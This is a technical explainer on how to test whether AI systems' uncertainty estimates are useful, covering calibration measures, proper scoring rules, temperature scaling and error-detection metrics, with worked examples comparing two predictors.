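# How to Tell Whether an AI System's Uncertainty Estimates Are Useful

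## What an uncertainty estimate is and what is needed to test one

An uncertainty estimate is a number that an AI system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be wrong. A medical image classifier may output "benign" with a probability of 0.93, and a chatbot may, on request, give a confidence of 80% in its answer. People could use these numbers to decide which answers to accept, which to check by hand, and when to stop a robot or a software agent before it does damage. They should do so only if the numbers carry information about errors, and the only way to find out is to compare the estimates with actual outcomes.

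A model's confidence scores cannot be taken on trust, because two models can report nearly the same average confidence and differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several commercial models on 102 questions about images of charts and tables, and recorded the confidence, from 0 to 100, that came with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% of the questions right. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had an average confidence of 97.8 but got only 84.3% right.

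In this report, a predictor is any system that gives an answer, forecast or action, from an image classifier to a language model that operates a computer. An uncertainty score is a number that should be higher when the predictor is more likely to be wrong. It doesn't have to be a probability, so a count of hedging words in a reply would qualify. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 offered as the probability that the answer is right. Subtracting a confidence from 1 gives an uncertainty score, but converting an uncertainty score into a confidence requires data on how often the predictor errs at each value of the score.

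An error is a single wrong prediction. A run is a whole attempt at a task, such as a robot trying to pick up a cup or an agent trying to book a flight, and a failure is a run that ends badly. An agent can issue a wrong command, receive an error message and try again, so a run may contain several errors without being a failure.

### Where the scores come from

Any network that sorts inputs into classes outputs a probability for each class, and the largest of these can serve as a confidence score without extra computation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe this score as the standard baseline for methods that need more computation. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, found no method that clearly beat it at detecting errors on seven tabular datasets.

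An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same task, each from a different random starting point. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement among them is the uncertainty score. Developers commonly use five networks, which takes five times as much computation as using one.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Each pass over an input switches off some of the network's internal units at random, so repeated passes give slightly different outputs, and the spread of those outputs is the uncertainty score. The passes resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to understate uncertainty on inputs far from the training data.

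Uncertainty estimates can also come from a language model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely they spread. It is 1 bit when two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and about 0.08 bits when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. But token entropy also reflects differences in wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing. A model that divides its probability between them has a high token entropy even though the answer is the same.

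Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. The tester asks the same question several times and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence this way. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also gets a confidence of 1.

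Stated confidence is the easiest uncertainty estimate to obtain, because the tester only has to ask the model for it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes numerical replies from hedging language such as "probably", which the tester has to translate into a number.

### Noise, missing knowledge and unfamiliar data

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, however many rolls they have seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the predictor has not learned, and under the usual definition, more data would remove it.

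For an ensemble there is a standard way to compute the division:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement among the members

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose an ensemble of two members answers a yes-or-no question. If both members give each answer a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one member gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no" a probability of 1, the averaged prediction is the same and still has an entropy of 1 bit. But each member's own prediction now has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit counts as epistemic.

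The division is less firm than the formula suggests. A coin toss looks aleatoric until someone measures the coin's exact motion, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes, so the label depends on the analyst's choice of model. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possible explanations to two, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the explanations disagree, but near its minimum if measured by how many remain.

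*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual formula and the usual definition cannot both hold. The proof uses two regions of data and a hidden fair coin. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The predictor has to predict a label in the second region, where the label is whatever the coin shows. The formula classes the resulting one bit of uncertainty as entirely epistemic. Yet more data from the first region never reduces it, while a single observation from the second removes it. Young also shows that disagreement among the members of an ensemble can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains, because the disagreement reflects how developers trained the members.

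Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. A system's uncertainty estimates can still be tested, because a wrong answer is an error whatever caused it. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and a missing fact calls for a search or a referral to someone else.

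Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was built on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or users may start asking about events later than the training data. Scores that are reliable on familiar data can mislead after such a change. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend testing under shift directly, for example by corrupting images by increasing amounts.

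### What every test needs

Nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a single answer, so Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, separate the number a method produces from the quality of that number, which is harder to establish. A confidence of 0.6 is compatible with the answer being right or wrong. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 appears only over many cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the intuition that one expects roughly 60 of 100 events to occur at 0.6 and roughly 90 at 0.9.

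A test therefore needs a fixed predictor, a score, a rule for what counts as an error, and a set of cases.

The predictor has to stay fixed because different predictors make different errors, and some errors are easier to detect than others. If two scores are tested on different models, one may look better because of the model it was tested on. Bouvier and colleagues therefore compare scores only within one underlying model when the task concerns that model's errors.

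The tester has to specify the whole procedure that produces the score, including the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight language models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that a user supplied. Two tests of "stated confidence" that use different prompts may therefore test different scores.

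The rule for what counts as an error needs more care than it seems to. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, estimate its chance of resolving each one, and then attempt them all. The raw count was 13 successes out of 100. But eight of the problems already had solutions when the model gave its estimates, including two solved by the model itself. Two later answers exploited missing conditions in the wording of the question, and three other entries were not clear true-or-false questions. Removing all of these leaves 9 successes out of 87. Computer-checked proofs could not have settled the count on their own, because a proof can be valid even when the statement it proves is badly worded.

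Sánchez had a similar problem in a separate experiment on financial documents. The automatic grader did not require an exact match with the reference answer, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the grader worked. A grading rule is even harder to write for agents, because whether one step succeeded may depend on what happens several steps later.

The choice of cases limits what a test can establish. Sánchez's document experiment used the same 41 questions with only the relevant documents in the folder and again with many irrelevant documents added. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%, so a test with only the relevant documents would have overestimated its accuracy with the irrelevant ones added. In the conjecture study, the model listed only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance, so the results can't be used to assess lower confidence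 estimates. The study also had only nine successes, which leaves the success rate uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 18.5%.

### Order, level and timing

A test must distinguish between a score's order and its level. The order is how the score ranks cases from most to least doubtful, and the level is how large the numbers are. For example, halving every confidence changes the level but not the order.

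In the conjecture study, the level of the estimates was poor but their order was useful. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated chance of success on the 87 problems averaged 0.617, which amounts to about 54 expected solutions, but it found only 9. It solved 2 of the 42 problems with a stated chance between 0.50 and 0.59, and 3 of the 8 between 0.80 and 0.89. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start near the top of the list, but should not have planned on the stated success rate. The level can also be too low. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence was below its accuracy on all four types of question.

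Uncertainty estimates can also have the right level without a useful order. Lin and colleagues point out that a predictor that always reports its own overall accuracy has a perfect level, but the number can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Höltgen similarly describes calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as informing people how many events will occur but not which ones. Evaluators therefore use calibration measures to test the level and error-detection measures to test the order.

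When predictions form a sequence, their timing also matters. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person, and low confidence reported at the end of the run comes too late to prevent that mistake. Correct confidences for the individual steps also don't determine how likely the whole run is to succeed. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and reports 0.5 for each. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the run succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the run never succeeds. The step confidences are correct in both cases, but their product, 0.25, is wrong in both. Alarms raised during a run therefore need to be tested separately.

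### Two predictors with the same answers

A small example lets us compare the measures on the same numbers. Predictor A gives ten answers, with confidences falling from 0.99 to 0.90. The answers at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 are wrong, and the other seven are right. Predictor B gives the same ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.70.

| Answer | Confidence of A | Confidence of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
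| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | right |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.70 | right |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.70 | right |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.70 | right |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.70 | right |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.70 | right |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | wrong |

A and B give identical answers, so both are 70% accurate, and any difference in usefulness must come from their confidences. A's average confidence is 0.945. B's is 0.70, which matches its accuracy, but B gives no reason to check one answer before another. Which predictor is better may depend on whether the user needs to forecast how many of the ten answers are wrong or has time to recheck only three of them.

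## Calibration: do stated probabilities match what happens?

A predictor is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence indicates. Among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other confidence it uses. In symbols:

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c

Whether a predictor meets this condition depends on the cases. A model can be calibrated on trivia questions and overconfident in mathematics.

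### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces it to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920. To build one, the tester groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

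Dividing predictor A's ten answers into five bins of two gives these points:

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.985 | 1.00 | −0.015 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.965 | 1.00 | −0.035 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.945 | 0.50 | 0.445 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.925 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.405 |

Two of A's points are just above the diagonal and three are far below it. Predictor B's diagram has a single point, on the diagonal at 0.70.

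Guo, Pleiss and colleagues warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains. A point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand, so it helps to plot a histogram of the confidences alongside the diagram.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in which each bin counts in proportion to its number of answers:

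ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers.

A's ECE depends on how its answers are binned. With all ten answers in one bin, it is |0.70 − 0.945| = 0.245. The five bins in the table give 0.265, and ten bins with one answer each give 0.309. B's answers all have the same confidence, so they always fall into one bin, and B's ECE is 0.

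A's ECE rises from 0.245 to 0.265 because A is slightly underconfident on its first four answers and overconfident on average on the rest. These gaps partly cancel in a single bin but add up in separate bins. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For any choice of bins, they construct a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Its calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins.

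The further rise to 0.309 has a different cause. A bin with one answer has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so any confidence in between leaves a gap, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Putting each of B's answers in its own bin would raise B's ECE from 0 to 0.42 and make B look worse than A.

Larger bins have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a predictor gives ten answers a confidence of 0.7, and each has a 70% chance of being right. Exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, and the expected ECE is 0.11. With 1,000 answers, the expected ECE falls to about 0.01. B's ECE of exactly 0 is therefore partly luck.

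So wide bins tend to understate ECE, and small samples tend to overstate it. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

Putting the same number of answers in each bin prevents some bins from being nearly empty. Neural networks often give most of their answers a confidence close to 1, so if the bins have equal width, the lower ones can end up with only a handful of answers.

A debiased estimator subtracts the gap expected from chance alone. For squared gaps, the correction in each bin is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n_b − 1). With A's answers in one bin, this reduces the squared gap from 0.060 to 0.037, so the gap falls from 0.245 to 0.19. Each bin needs at least two answers, because with only one the correction divides by zero. The method comes from meteorology. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than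 in proportion to the number of bins, as it does without the correction.

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE uses no bins. It averages the differences between outcome and confidence over nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight, and a fixed procedure chooses how wide "nearby" is. Smoothing also fixes a flaw in the exact, unbinned ECE, which can jump after a tiny change in the predictor. If B gave its right answers a confidence of 0.701 and its wrong ones 0.699, its exact ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.42, while its smooth ECE would hardly change.

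It is less clear how much these problems matter in practice. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared ordinary binned ECE with a smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. But ECE is easier to estimate on large image test sets than on many language model tests, which have a few hundred questions or fewer. An ECE from such a small test is hard to interpret without knowing the number of questions and the choice of bins.

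ECE also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) reports it alongside calibration-in-the-large, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. This difference is +0.245 for A, which indicates overconfidence, and 0 for B. It requires no bins, so it is a good first check, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

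### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the confidence and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report raises it.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the predictor reports q. The expected penalty is

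p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and about 0.27 for reporting 0.95.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a predictor that is right 70% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A predictor trained on such a rule would learn to exaggerate.

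The logarithmic score is another strictly proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 gets an infinite penalty. Developers usually train classifiers and language models to minimise this score, which they call cross-entropy.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a predictor that always reports its overall accuracy gets an ECE of 0 even if it has information about which answers are more likely to be wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the Brier score alongside ECE.

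### What the Brier score is made of

A's Brier score is 0.258 and B's is 0.210 (lower is better). A's three wrong answers account for almost all of its score, because each had a confidence of at least 0.90.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy of the answers that received it. A lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those accuracies and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the predictor separates answers that are mostly right from answers that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus the overall accuracy, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It does not depend on the confidences.

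B has a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A gives every answer a different confidence, so each answer would form its own group and the decomposition would have the same problem as ECE with one answer per bin. Splitting A's answers into two groups is more informative. The four answers with the highest confidence are all correct, and three of the other six are correct.

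Recalibration means adjusting confidences so that they match observed frequencies. After recalibration, A gives the top four answers a confidence of 1.0 and the other six 0.5.

| Predictor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| A, in two groups | 0.109 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.259 |
| Recalibrated A | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |

(The Brier score for A differs slightly from 0.258 because the grouping treats all confidences within a group as equal.)

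Recalibration removed A's reliability penalty without changing its resolution. A's confidences contained information about which answers were right, but they didn't match how often its answers were right. Recalibrating B would achieve nothing, because its confidences already matched its accuracy and contained no information about which answers were right.

For illustration, this example fits the new confidences to the same ten answers used to score them. A real test fits them on one set of cases and scores them on another. Four right answers in a row are weak evidence for a confidence of 1.0, and a single error at that level would make the logarithmic score infinite.

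Brier scores also need care when predictors differ in accuracy, because the uncertainty term is largest when half the answers are right. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions, with a confidence of 0.25 each time, has an expected Brier score of about 0.19. That is better than B's 0.210, although B is right far more often. The score measures how well the confidences predict right and wrong answers, and the guesser's confidences do this fairly well because they match the guesser's chance of being right.

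### Temperature scaling

The most common way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that minimises the logarithmic score on held-out data. Since every logit is divided by the same number, the top class stays the same and accuracy does not change.

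With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 into about 0.81 and 0.19. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the method also works on probabilities alone, so it can be applied to A by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. The best temperature for A's ten answers is about 2.9. It moves the confidences from 0.90–0.99 to 0.68–0.83, keeps their order, and lowers the Brier score from 0.258 to about 0.194. That is still higher than recalibrated A's 0.150, because a single temperature cannot reproduce the sharp drop in accuracy after the fourth answer.

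Guo and colleagues used the method on image and text classifiers of the time. One 110-layer image network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fitted thousands of numbers instead raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted the noise in the held-out data. They suggest that networks become overconfident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

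Fitting the temperature on a small held-out set is risky because the network may get every case right. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which would turn every confidence into 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that recalibration never makes the network more confident than it was.

### How well calibrated are recent language models?

A model's calibration depends on how developers trained it and on which kind of confidence the tester measures. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 650 evaluations of open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence by how many had the same meaning. The questions came from two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

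Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly. Small models did about as well as large ones. The proposed explanation is that the training loss is a proper score. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it got right 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and that adjustment should already have been made in training. This explanation requires the model to be able to predict which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing.

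Further training often made calibration worse. Many models tuned to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of one model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers, using a loss that is not a proper score.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, and it made base models underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often only narrowly ahead of the others, so confidence was well below accuracy.

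While these results concern agreement among sampled answers, tests of stated confidence in commercial models have had mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The questions covered spatial reasoning, high-precision arithmetic, word lookup and matters that nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than the benchmark's baseline of calibrated random guessing. In Sánchez's test on charts and tables, GPT-5.6-sol was close to calibrated on average and Gemini-3.1-Pro was overconfident.

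The largest gap comes from the conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's mean confidence exceeded its success rate by 0.51. The model chose the problems itself, which probably widened the gap, since picking the highest estimates tends to favor those that are too high. The gap might be smaller if someone else chose the conjectures.

### Numerical predictions

When a system predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the prediction is rarely exactly correct, so "right" or "wrong" describes the outcome poorly. Instead of a single number, the system can output an interval or a probability distribution.

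Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be close to 90%. Lower coverage means that the intervals are too narrow and the system is overconfident. A system can get high coverage by predicting very wide intervals, such as a temperature range spanning hundreds of degrees, so testers also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. If two systems both have the right coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative.

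The interval score combines the two and is a proper scoring rule. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval from 10 to 20 has a penalty of 10 if the true value is 15, and a penalty of 70 if it is 23.

If the system outputs a variance with each prediction, the tester can compare it with the actual squared error, because the variance is the system's estimate of the average squared error. The tester groups predictions with similar standard deviations (the square root of the variance) and compares the predicted error with the actual error in each group. If the predicted standard deviation in a group is 2 and the typical error is 3, the system underestimates its errors there. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) divides each group's gap by the predicted value, which gives 0.5 in this case, and averages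 the results over the groups.

The choice among these measures can change the conclusion. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. When they applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets, at least one measure improved and another got worse for nearly every combination of method and dataset. A researcher could therefore make most methods look good by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

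The disagreement arises partly because the measures respond to different things. Several proper scoring rules ranked the real datasets in the same order as plain prediction error, which does not use the uncertainty estimates, so those scores mostly reflected accuracy in that comparison.

The researchers also took perfectly calibrated predictions and made every standard deviation 10% too small. Measures based on coverage usually detected the change, but proper scoring rules generally moved by less than the 3% the study required to count as detection. This is expected, because a proper score is nearly flat around its minimum. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, a standard deviation that is 10% too small raises the expected logarithmic score by only about 0.012. Testers therefore need a calibration measure to detect small miscalibration and a proper score to compare whole forecasts. Wibbeke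 and colleagues found that ENCE and a measure combining coverage and width were the most dependable for detecting miscalibration.

### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel between groups of cases. Suppose five of B's ten questions were in English and five in Hindi, and B got all the English ones and two of the Hindi ones right. Its confidence of 0.70 would be too low by 0.30 in English and too high by 0.30 in Hindi. Its overall ECE would still be 0, and a Hindi speaker who relied on that figure would be badly misled.

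Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school-level mathematics and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. If a test had pooled the two sets, these opposite errors would have partly cancelled out.

Intervals can also cover 90% of cases overall but 100% of one half and 80% of the other. If the second half contains the sickest patients or the most unusual weather, the intervals are too narrow where users need them most.

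Errors can also cancel between classes, and most tests check only the confidence in the top answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that predicts a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor may care more about whether the 10% is correct, which a test of the top answer doesn't check. Testing each class separately solves this problem. Temperature scaling may not fix the errors such a test finds, because it applies the same correction to every class.

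The obvious remedy is to measure calibration separately in every group that matters, such as each language, hospital or type of question. A stricter requirement, multicalibration, is that the system be calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups.

Both need more data than a single average does. If a tester divides 1,000 answers into 20 groups of 50, a perfectly calibrated predictor with a confidence of 0.7 will show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.05 per group by chance, and a few groups will look much worse. Testers are less likely to mistake this noise for miscalibration if they choose the groups before seeing the results and check any suspicious group on new cases.

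## Error detection: is uncertainty higher on wrong answers?

Error detection depends on how a predictor ranks its answers by confidence, not on how high the confidences are. If uncertainty is higher on wrong answers, a person with limited time can check the most uncertain answers first.

The usual test treats error detection as a second classification problem. The first is the predictor's own task, such as telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. In the second, the uncertainty score has to separate the predictor's wrong answers from its right ones. A published figure may describe either problem, so it helps to check which one it describes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty methods on over 242,000 photographs of the retina. Its AUROC of about 0.9 for glaucoma measures how well the models separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, not how well the uncertainty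 scores identify wrong answers.

### The ROC curve

To act on an uncertainty score, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every answer above it. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The table shows what happens to predictor A's ten answers as the threshold falls, starting with the answer in which A has least confidence. (Answers 5, 8 and 10 are wrong.)

| Flagged answers | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
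|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.50 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 7 to 10 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.40 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.50 |
| all | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0.30 |

The second column gives the detection rate, the share of errors flagged at that threshold. The third gives the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. A's curve starts at zero and moves up by 1/3 for each error and right by 1/7 for each correct answer. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is made up of seven rectangles of width 1/7. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and then 1 four times, so the area is 0.81.

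Counting pairs gives the same number and makes it easier to interpret. Three errors and seven correct answers form 21 pairs. The error at 0.95 has lower confidence than four of the correct answers, the error at 0.92 than six, and the error at 0.90 than all seven. So 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, or 0.81. AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. Ties count as half, so B, which has the same confidence in every answer, has an AUROC of 0.5.

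Temperature scaling kept the order of A's confidences, so the AUROC stayed at 0.81. With more than two classes, it can change the order, because its effect on the top probability depends on all the other logits. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) compared 484 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most of them.

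An AUROC is weak evidence when the test contains few errors. There are 120 ways to place three errors in a ranking of ten answers, and 11 of them give an AUROC of at least 17/21. A score unrelated to errors would do at least as well as A about 9% of the time. A test with a thousand answers but only three errors would be hardly more conclusive.

### When errors are rare

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established much of the test procedure that researchers still use. They took the largest class probability as the score and measured how well it detected errors in image, text and speech tasks. These were their results on three sets of images:

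| Images | Error rate | AUROC | Precision–recall area | Area for a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The ranking of the network's probabilities was useful, even though the probabilities themselves were misleadingly high. Its confidence averaged 86% on the digits it got wrong and was 91% when the researchers gave it random noise.

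Unlike AUROC, the precision–recall area in the table depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is another name for the detection rate. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each point where lowering the threshold catches another error. For A these precisions are 1, 0.67 and 0.5, so the area is 0.72. A random score has an area about equal to the error rate, which is 0.30 for both A and B.

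Precision matters when errors are rare because even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold catches 90% of the errors while flagging 5% of the correct answers. It flags 90 wrong answers and 495 correct ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers are wrong. This threshold still looks excellent on an ROC curve. *Robot-WATCHDOG*, a 2026 system for detecting failures in robots, uses the area under the precision–recall curve for this reason.

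However, the precision–recall area changes with the error rate even when the order does not, so a higher value may reflect more errors rather than better detection. If we replaced each of A's correct answers with ten copies of it, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its error rate would fall from 30% to 4% and its precision–recall area from 0.72 to 0.42. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC but the highest precision–recall area, largely because the network made so many errors on it. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that differences in this area between models on the same dataset were typically similar to the differences in their classification performance.

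Another option is to fix the detection rate and report the false-alarm rate. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) uses the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. With only three errors, 95% detection means catching all three, so A would have to flag three of its seven correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 43%. Catching two of the three would require flagging only one correct answer, a rate of 14%. The measure depends heavily on the few errors that are hardest to detect. This is appropriate if missing an error would do serious harm, but it makes the result unstable on small tests.

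### Accepting only the most confident answers

When a system accepts its most confident answers and sends the rest to a person, coverage is the share of answers that it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. For A, accepting answers from the most confident downwards gives these values:

| Coverage | 10–40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
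|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of A | 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| Best possible order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.300 |

A could answer four of the ten questions without an error. Its selective risk rises to 0.20 at the fifth answer, which is wrong, and then falls because the next two answers are correct.

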